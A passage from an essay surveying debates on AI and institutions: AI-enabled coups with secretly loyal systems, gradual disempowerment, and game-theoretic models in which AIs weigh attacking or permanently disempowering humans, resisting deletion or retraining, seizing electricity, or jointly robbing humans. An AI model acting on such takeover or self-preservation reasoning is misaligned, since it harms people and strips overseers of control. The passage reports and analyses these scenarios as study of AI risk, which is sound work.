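The power to withhold cooperation matters most where governments use force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. According to their summary, even dictators currently rely on other people to stay in power, because force requires soldiers and government requires civil servants. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days.

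The fewer people an order requires, the less likely it is that someone will block it by refusing. For a rough calculation, suppose that an order fails if anyone needed to carry it out refuses, and that each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that all of them obey is about 13 per cent. If machines do most of the work and only five people are needed, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. This calculation treats each decision as independent, but real soldiers watch one another, much as the traders in the marketplace game did, so one refusal may set off many others or may end with the refuser's arrest. Many terrible orders have also found enough people willing to carry them out. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, but a ruler with an automated army would not face it at all.

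Davidson and colleagues focus on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI. These people might replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies.

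Unlike the managers in *Gradual Disempowerment*, these plotters intend to take power. The gradual process could still make that easier. A government might automate its police and tax offices for ordinary reasons, such as saving money and reducing corruption, and a later president would inherit a state that needed few people's consent.

AI systems might refuse some orders themselves. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one compromised system to control everything. These safeguards might be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to decide which orders an AI system should refuse, and a president planning a coup would try to influence that decision or get a system that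 wouldn't refuse.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI systems involved, since he could not easily use people to control them. If those systems had aims of their own, his coup might let them take power instead.

### When people need each other less

Fewer people would notice a change in how neighbours, friends and relatives treat each other. The essay *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, which began as a short speech, presents a speculative story in which AI gradually weakens people's dependence on one another. It identifies "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well" as the main danger and plays down the danger from hostile machines. Part of the appeal, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that companies can use AI systems to supply unlimited patience and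 affection, which few people find in their friends. A growing number of users already describe AI models as close friends.

Reciprocity, the practice of returning favours, depends partly on what people stand to lose if they stop. In an example using the payoffs from Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, two neighbours each get 3 in any round in which they help each other. One who takes help without giving it gets 4, but after that neither helps and each gets 1 a round. If there is an even chance after every round that they will deal with each other again, a neighbour who keeps helping can expect 6 in total (3, plus half of 3, plus a quarter of 3, and so on). One who cheats can expect 5 (4 at once and a total of 1 from later rounds), so even a selfishneighbour has reason to help.

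Suppose each neighbour has an AI system that provides help worth 2.5 a round whenever the other neighbour stops helping. A neighbour who cheats can then expect 4 at once and 2.5 later, or 6.5 in total, so a selfish neighbour will cheat. More generally, if the AI's help is worth *a* per round, mutual help lasts among selfish people only if the chance of another round is at least 1/(4 − *a*).

| Value of AI help per round | Chance of another round needed to keep selfish neighbours helping |
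|---|---|
| 1 (no better than having no help) | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 (as good as a helpful neighbour) | 100% |

Reciprocity can therefore break down while the machine is still less helpful than the neighbour. The loss is small for two people who both have AI help. Somebody who cannot afford AI help may lose a helpful neighbour and be left with a payoff of 1, even though nobody intended to harm him.

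Most people are less selfish than the players in this game. They enjoy being useful, and they visit friends who have nothing to offer except company. Friendship and family life also survived when insurance, supermarkets and state pensions replaced much of what relatives and neighbours used to provide. But those services replaced dependence on a few familiar people with dependence on many strangers, who needed customers and colleagues in turn. An AI system could reduce both kinds of dependence. Whether norms of reciprocity would survive is uncertain, since nobody has observed a society in which people could get nearly everything they wanted without one another.

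### Courts, universities and the press from the inside

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think AI is already damaging institutions that still employ many people. Their paper *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, rather than the particular courts and hospitals where people practise it. Those norms survive because people learn them from one another at work and believe in the purpose they serve.

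Hartzog and Silbey make three charges against AI. The first is that it erodes expertise. An employee who takes over from another learns the work and adapts it to new circumstances, but when an AI system takes over, nobody learns the work, and the skills of the people who used to do it fade. They cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. The workers were describing their own habits, so the survey cannot show that their abilities had declined.

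Their second charge is that AI cuts decision-making short. When a case passes from a clerk to a judge and then to an appeal court, several people have the chance to object, but an automated decision may give nobody that chance. The third is that AI isolates people, so they get less practice at the disagreement and compromise that institutions need. Hartzog and Silbey expect all of this to come from AI systems working as designed, not from misuse, and they expect pressure to save money and finish quickly to defeat most safeguards.

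Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. He argues that they compare the defects of real AI systems with an ideal of how courts and universities are supposed to work. Many people with a legal problem cannot afford a lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect AI advice is no advice. Perlman wants institutions to examine each use of AI separately and weigh its harms against its benefits. Paul Horwitz discusses both papers in *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (2026), a review for the online law journal Jotwell.

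Perlman's point is a good answer to the claim that AI must make institutions worse, but a weaker answer to the worry about expertise. An AI system could help thousands of tenants challenge an eviction while law firms stopped hiring the beginners who would have become experienced lawyers and judges. The benefits would be immediate, but the harm would appear perhaps twenty years later, so an institution that weighed each use of AI separately could easily miss it. Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as asking for precaution because they believe the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible.

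Horwitz thinks much of the damage to institutions came before AI. He cites the New York Times in 2020, when reporters demanded a say over the opinion pages, which a separate department ran, and the publisher gave in. He also cites the public's long loss of trust in institutions of every kind. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. If so, keeping AI out of courts and newspapers would not restore them, as Hartzog and Silbey accept in a footnote.

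Their case also rests partly on the weaknesses of present systems. They object that AI makes things up and can only look backwards because it learns from existing data. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. A superintelligent AI might make few factual errors and adapt quickly to new circumstances. The worry about lost expertise would then become more serious. A judge who overruled such a system would usually be wrong, so she would have good reason to defer to it, and after a few decades judges might no longer be able to tell when it was mistaken or serving somebody else's interests.

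Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) extends the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. He describes a chain in which people hand over decisions because they are slower than machines, lose the ability to make them, and so become less and less able to resist. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that lost ability is a link in this chain but disagrees with Sahoo about when people's thinking begins to decline. The timing affects what institutions can do. A court that still has capable judges could have them decide some cases without AI, much as aviation regulators encourage pilots to practise flying by hand. That would be slow and expensive, and the courts with the longest backlogs would find the practice hardest to sustain.

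## The view that institutions would bind AI systems and adapt to them

On the third view, institutions could bind AI systems much as they bind corporations. Courts make corporations keep their contracts and pay for the damage they do, even though corporations are not human, their aims often conflict with those of their customers, and the largest are far richer than almost anyone who sues them. Robin Hanson thinks AI systems would have reasons of their own to uphold a law that also protects people. Other defenders expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to stay in charge of it, or people to fight back once they see what they stand to lose.

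### Why the strong might keep the law

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people should judge future robots, by which he means AI systems in general, as they would judge the citizens of other countries if they had to emigrate. An emigrant would want neighbours who bought what she had to offer, sold her good things cheaply and did not rob her. She would care little how they answered surveys about their values, and would not look for a country of weak or stupid people. While robots are only somewhat more capable than people, the two can trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like pensioners who have retired abroad. They will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, so they will mainly need the robots to respect property.

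Many of Hanson's readers expected the locals to kill the pensioners instead. He replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that the rest of society could already rob or exterminate its retirees if enough people agreed to, but does not. He quoted his 1994 essay, in which he asked why short people don't revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. They would have to organise in secret, many of them have tall friends, and the blond ones might fear being next. Robots that lived and traded among people under the same laws would face similar obstacles. Hanson admits that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and one reader pointed out that genocide has not been rare in the past 200 years. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson therefore recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

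Another critic, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that an AI system that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson doesn't deny that values matter, but his argument is most useful if nobody can reliably give AI systems the right ones. In that case, engineers presumably can't make the systems value obeying the law either, so the systems would need a selfish reason to obey it.

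*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that self-interest could lead even AI systems without kindness to uphold laws that protect the weak. It describes law as roughly a promise by everyone in a large group to side with the victim whenever somebody strong attacks somebody weak. To rob a minority of the group, a robber would have to persuade members who hold most of its power to break the promise at the same time. Everyone he approaches has a reason to report him, so his risk of being reported grows with each person he asks. Those who join him also set a precedent for robbing minorities, and might belong to the next minority that is robbed.

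The same essay describes two situations in which the protection would fail. In the first, an AI system stronger than everyone else combined would need no allies and could ignore the law. In the second, a large group of AI systems could keep the law among themselves but deny people its protection, if the line between AI systems and people were obvious enough. Each system could then expect the others to join in robbing humans without any conspiracy, and none would need to fear being robbed next, because robbing humans would look like a special case.

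Georgia drew such a line between Cherokee and white landowners in the 1830s. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had no authority over Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. The U.S. Army drove most of the remaining Cherokee west in 1838, and white Georgians did not conclude from any of this that their own farms were unsafe.

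The LessWrong essay suggests blurring the line between humans and robots by having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and it warns against giving humans and robots separate laws. This would be difficult because people differ from software that can copy itself much more obviously than short people differ from tall ones, and because the law already treats AI systems as property.

### How contracts could turn a conflict into trade

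In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that treating AI systems as property makes conflict more likely. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with those of their owners. A company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it at will, and the state will take the company's side if the system resists. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down or taking total control of them, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans. Either side can instead ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

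| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, but with more at stake, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The same holds for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

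Threatening to punish the AIs would do little to deter an attack, because they already expect to be deleted. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that AIs with this right get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey while humans exploit them, and the humans get 3,500. The AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would give them 1,000.

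But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share if the AIs obeyed. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation to leaving the AIs alone, so no split would satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because every improvement for the AIs comes at humans' expense.

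Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. In their example of an ordinary sale, the goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, and the price is 3. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so sensible people don't trade, and each gets 1. If a court can enforce the contract, cheating yields only 2, and both do better by keeping their word. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time under the same kind of contract. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and the two sides can make another one afterwards.

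At 3 per deal, each side earns 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. The figures are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their relative sizes matter. They argue that a war can happen only once, while trade can keep creating wealth.

Only future deals affect whether an AI would do better to trade or attack. An AI that expected to have no use for people after another 1,000 deals would earn 3,000 from trade, so it would do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein say that peace would simply need more deals if the players cared less about distant gains, but this is true only up to a point. If trade has a fixed chance of ending after each deal, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. With one deal a day, the risk of trade ending within a year would have to be below about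 20 per cent. With one deal a week, it would have to be below about 3 per cent.

Contracts also don't guarantee peace. Once trade is worth more than an attack, each side prefers to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still prefers to attack if it expects to be attacked. This is a coordination problem, like the choice between the two marketplaces. The table shows how sure each side must be that the other won't attack for trading to be the better choice, assuming neither discounts the future.

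| Deals expected | Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein think law could supply some of this confidence, because humans who made the effort to grant AIs rights would show that they intended to trade. Without those legal rights, a police officer or judge would also be unlikely to protect an AI's property, even if they accepted the game-theoretic argument for doing so.

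Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side would have lost something by going without the other's goods, and greed or religion can override the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein also quote a history of Portugal in which the Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, as one would expect from Hanson's argument, but the loss of trade did not save the victims.

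### What people could still offer

The deals can continue only while people have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to become better than people at every task, but they think trade could survive because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. She saves money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for work it valued more.

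This depends on which resource the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but not chips. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's electricity supply. It would also do the maintenance itself, since it would use less power than a human worker. Salib and Goldstein hope that a more powerful AI would be less likely to run short of energy, because it could help to build fusion reactors. But it could equally find new uses for the extra power.

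Both sides might still prefer peace to war, even if people had nothing to sell. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more. If the AIs instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, people could expect 4.9 per cent from fighting. The AIs would give up at most 6.9 per cent to avoid it, so peace would still be possible, but on terms that few people would now accept.

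Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would fail with an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses and had no use for human work, because it would gain nothing from peace. They think only an extremely powerful system would meet those conditions, and that some superintelligent systems would not. If so, the proposal would help most with AI of roughly human ability, and might give people more time before something stronger arrived.

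Property rights might also help make AIs more powerful, since an AI that can own property can buy computing power and weapons. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw the rights of any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. These limits seem prudent, but they would require separate laws for humans and AIs, which the LessWrong essay warns against. A society could find it hard to combine these safeguards with Hanson's blurred line between humans and AIs.

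### Whether people would keep their property

Hanson's pensioners could be very comfortable if their savings were safe. If people kept only 1 per cent of an economy 1,000 times as large as today's, they would together be ten times as rich as they are now. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can fully replace workers, almost all income will go to owners of capital. They worried mainly about inequality between human owners and proposed heavier taxes on the richest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in his reply, *Dos Capital*, that people could not count on keeping their capital if AI systems did all the work.

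People who expect property to survive can point out that AI systems would need secure ownership to deal with one another. Cancelling every human share and land title would also disrupt the banks, companies and contracts that depended on them. Societies can also protect owners who have little political power. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreigners and foreign companies often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

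However, they explain this by the benefits of doing business with foreigners, and Hanson's pensioners would have much less business to offer. AI systems also would not have to abolish property rights to take people's property. In 1887, Congress began dividing the land of Native American tribes into private plots. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million by 1934. The government sold off much of the land as surplus, and many families lost their plots through tax debts, fraud or sales they had little choice but to make. Most of these transfers were legal under laws that Native Americans had not written.

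A person dealing with superintelligent lawyers and salesmen could be in a similar position. She might protect herself with an equally capable AI adviser, but the adviser would have to be loyal to her, so her property would still depend on an AI system's values. The argument that property would survive is therefore strongest if many people have loyal AI systems and no single system dominates.

### Whether slow adoption keeps institutions in charge

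The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect none of this to become urgent soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies still have to build products from them, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first, and took about 40 years to learn to redesign their buildings and working methods around the motors.

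Organisations have to be especially careful where mistakes can kill people. One American company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In independent tests, it missed about two-thirds of the cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators reason to demand evidence before they trust the next product. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's abilities from its power, which depends on the accounts, machines and decisions that people let it control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, with audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may do.

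By some recent figures, AI use seems to be growing too fast to fit this account. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

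Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that using a tool differs from reorganising an institution around it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Work seems to have piled up at stages that AI did not speed up as much. Still, Anthropic needed no regulator's permission to let Claude write its code, whereas a hospital or court has to answer to outsiders. Adoption may be fastest where institutions have the least control over it, including in AI development itself. New companies could also organise their work around AI from the start, avoiding the slow reorganisation that protects older ones.

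In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed with several forecasters who expect much faster progress, including Daniel Kokotajlo, that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect institutions to have time before superintelligence arrives, but it is little evidence of whether they could control one.

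### Whether people would push back

Even a slow process could end badly if nobody resisted it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out how people might notice what was happening and stop it.

People respond to what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong, as the traders did when they switched markets because of a false count. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Jedlička expects such beliefs to create rival political blocs, one of people whose jobs depend on AI and another of people who have lost work or independence. He also points to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. An AI system that tells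 people how to live might provoke this urge, although others may grow attached to the system and defend it.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and more experience protecting workers, China's government can control companies and public debate more tightly, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way.

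Jedlička overstates his case against Kulveit and colleagues. They do consider voters, regulators and public opinion, but doubt that these would be strong enough. Jedlička himself notes that they expect automated security forces to prevent a revolution.

Resistance to new technology has had mixed results. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent troops and the machines stayed. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. They could stop production because the studios needed them, and they would lose that power once AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much as theirs. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, or that people might ignore the warnings. He adds in a footnote that a superintelligent AI might foresee, cause or steer social upheavals.

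He replies to the worry about timing that people may act before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superintelligent AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. Fear of a takeover could then lead governments to prevent one, making the prediction of a takeover self-defeating. Writers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders at that stage, so resistance would have a much better chance then than later.

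Rules made early are also based on poor information and can be hard to undo. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The wider track had allowed higher speeds in trials, but companies had already laid far more of the narrower one. Parliament made the narrower track, which British trains still use, the standard for most new lines. A government frightened by an AI disaster might likewise restrict advanced systems to its army and a few licensed companies. That could prevent some accidents, but it would also concentrate AI among the people Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to attempt a coup.

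## The view that AI could help build better institutions

Supporters of the fourth view agree with those of the second that AI could leave institutions without a purpose, but they think people would be better off without some of those institutions. An airline, for instance, can't investigate thousands of requests to find out whether each passenger's peanut allergy is life-threatening or only a nuisance, so it adopts one rule about nuts for everybody. If it could easily find out what each passenger needed, few people would miss the rule. Supporters think that much of law and government consists of similar stopgaps, and that AI could help people replace them.

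### Institutions as workarounds

North explained institutions by the cost of dealing with strangers. Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) applies the same idea to the modern state. Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because employing people is often cheaper than finding, instructing and checking outside contractors. Governments tax polluters for a similar reason. In principle, people could own the air around them and sell the right to pollute it, but millions of owners would have to negotiate, so it is easier for an official to estimate the damage and set a tax.

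If these costs shape institutions, institutions should change when the costs do. Hammond's example is taxis, which cities used to license because passengers had no other way to judge a stranger's car. Ride-sharing apps let passengers and drivers find and rate each other, and taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years.

Even money may be a workaround for the limits of barter. A baker who wants shoes needs money because the shoemaker may not want bread. Imas suggests in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* that AI agents might not need money if they could negotiate enough swaps. In a thesis for a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) describes agents that would find partners, negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf.

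### A bargain over noise

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest account of what these agents might do. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He begins with externalities, the harms that one person's actions cause others. Governments usually regulate them, but a regulator cannot know which household has a newborn baby and which is away for the summer. Coase argued that the people affected could settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining were easy. It rarely is, because they have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them.

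Krier thinks personal AI agents could do all of this for almost nothing. An agent might learn that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or that her child has asthma. It could then quote any diesel truck a high price for using her street, and the truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the agents would drop the price to clear the road for her.

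Suppose a café wants to hold a late concert that would earn it $600. It has twelve neighbours. Ten would need $20 each to feel no worse off, and two with babies would need $100 each, so the concert does $400 of harm. The café could compensate everyone and still gain $200. But if all thirteen parties spend an hour and a half bargaining, and value their time at $20 an hour, the bargaining costs $390. They would do better to leave the decision to the council, which bans music after ten o'clock. If AI agents can bargain on their behalf at a cost of $1 per party, the bargaining costs $13 and the deal leaves $187 to share.

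The parties still need to know who has to pay whom, which depends on whether the neighbours start with a right to quiet or the café starts with a right to play. Suppose the neighbours are poor and could raise only $150 between them to stop the concert, but would want $400 to put up with it.

| Value of the concert to the café | Neighbours have a right to quiet | Café has a right to play |
|---|---|---|
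| $600 | Concert, and the café pays at least $400 | Concert, and the café pays nothing |
| $300 | No concert | Concert, because the neighbours can offer only $150 |

If the concert is worth $600, it goes ahead under either rule, and the rule only determines who ends up richer. If it is worth $300, the rule also determines whether the concert happens. Krier accepts this, and notes that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. He would start with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. Agents would therefore make rights easier to trade, but people would still have to fight over who holds them initially.

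### People who hold out or exaggerate

A neighbour who can veto the concert might demand most of the $200 gain. Krier proposes a bargaining club to address this, in which each member privately names the least she would accept and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every member receives the same price, so exaggerating her minimum earns a member no extra money and may make the deal fail.

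A common price works badly for the café. It would have to be at least $100, or the two parents would refuse, and twelve payments of $100 come to $1,200. The concert would not happen, even though it would do more good than harm. The parents would also set the price, so they could still gain by exaggerating if the café had more to spend. Paying each neighbour the sum she named would cost less, but only if nobody lied.

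Faster computers don't solve this problem, because people have reason to hide what they know about themselves. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Cheap AI agents could arrange many of the deals that people now miss, but not all of them.

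Krier also suggests taxing people on the prices they name, which would discourage lying. With a 10 per cent tax, a neighbour who would lose $20 but claimed $200 would pay $20 instead of $2. However, the same tax would charge people more for having strong needs. A parent who honestly named $100 because her baby wakes easily would pay $10, five times as much as most of her neighbours.

Krier would settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal vote rather than with money. But somebody has to decide which matters go to a vote, and a developer and the residents would probably disagree about whether a new tower block should. Krier also keeps a smaller state, which would enforce contracts, protect basic rights and stop people from doing things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

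### When one side has the better agent

A superintelligent agent might get around the problem of hidden valuations by predicting what each person would accept. The result could be efficient but very unequal. If only the café's agent could do this, it would offer the neighbours just over $400 and keep nearly all of the gain. If both sides had equally good agents, they might settle near $500. An agent that misjudged its own user could accept $15 for a night when she would have wanted at least $20, and she might never notice.

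A commenter on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, objected that a world of contracts for everything would favour people with better agents, mostly the rich, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do. Krier expects agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. Until then, governments could supply basic agents, as they supply public defenders, or give everyone credits for computing time. But people don't use their phones to outwit one another, whereas they would use agents to negotiate, and a good agent is of limited use against a better one. A guaranteed minimum may therefore not be enough.

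Early trials support the worry. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) had language models buy and sell consumer goods, and found that customers' results varied considerably with the model that represented them. Microsoft researchers tested agents in a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave quick replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. Better models may not have this bias, but the finding shows that agents can save their users effort and still choose badly.

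It also matters who builds the agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect companies to design and profit from them, and think much will depend on whether an agent works within one company's platform or across several. A shop's agent may do less to find a lower price elsewhere. Krier trusts competition to drive out disloyal agents, since users could switch easily. Switching would be harder after an agent had spent ten years learning a user's habits, unless the user could transfer that record to a new agent.

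Some researchers would add rules and shared tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways to trace an agent's actions to the person behind it, influence how it deals with others, and detect and remedy the harm it does. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediating the design of agents to promote welfare, fairness and stability. These aims can favor different outcomes. Any payment between $400 and $600 produces the same total gain from the concert, so a mediator designed only to maximize total welfare would have no reason to prefer one split to another.

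### States that change or fail

Krier's bargains depend on a state that can enforce them, and Hammond doubts that today's states will survive without major changes. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People might learn to live without privacy, line their walls with lead, or give the government power to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to wear them would fail because each person would gain by cheating. Hammond thinks AI is already like these glasses because it can identify people by their walk and work out what they type from the sound of the keys.

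The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on staying in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The government might use AI to watch and control everyone, or might lose its authority to private groups that use AI better.

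Hammond expects a slow-moving American government to take the second path. In his scenario, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, new drugs wait in a growing backlog at the regulator, and tax audits collapse as AI accountants make everybody's finances more complicated. People who can afford it turn to private arbitration, private security and gated cities. By the 2040s, the world is divided into three groups: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies whose governments run on AI. He argues that a democracy would have to do three things to join the last group: adopt AI throughout its administration, give up the functions that AI makes unnecessary, and work out a new social contract.

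The taxi trade is a less alarming precedent than Hammond suggests. New York's taxi commission also licenses the drivers who work for ride-sharing apps, and in 2018 the city restricted new vehicles and moved to guarantee drivers a minimum rate of pay. After losing control of the market for a few years, the city regained some of it. A court system might not recover as easily, because litigants who had moved to private arbitration would have less reason to pay for public judges.

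Easier coordination can also make governments larger. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. The bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. Krier expects AI to make the state leaner, but an AI agent that can send a truck information about how much its user dislikes fumes could send the same information to an official.

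### Agents that understand norms

Prices also cannot replace most of the rules that neighbours live by. A guest who offered his host $40 for dinner would insult her, even if the meal were worth that much. An agent that acts for people therefore has to know which rules it may bargain over and which it should simply follow.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. In her model with the political scientist Barry Weingast, a social order needs an authority, formal or informal, that classifies acts as punishable or not, and enough people willing to punish the same acts. *Normative Modules* (2024) applies this to AI agents, which would have to work out whose classifications a group accepts and then respond to them. Joel Leibo and colleagues have a related theory of appropriateness, in which people usually decide how to act by asking what someone like them does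 in a situation like this one. The answer differs between a courtroom and a birthday party, so engineers cannot write one list of human values that works everywhere.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that well-behaved agents would not be enough. An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. Institutions also have incentives that distort the goals people bring to them. A user's wish for friendship becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform and quarterly revenue for its investors. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to design AI systems and institutions together.

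Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how designers represent values. A ranking of preferences records that somebody keeps scrolling, but not whether she values it or cannot stop. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what a system should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which would also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. An intermediary could use such a model to bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much their lives improved. They admit that few working examples exist. The company would also have an incentive to raise customers' scores without improving their lives.

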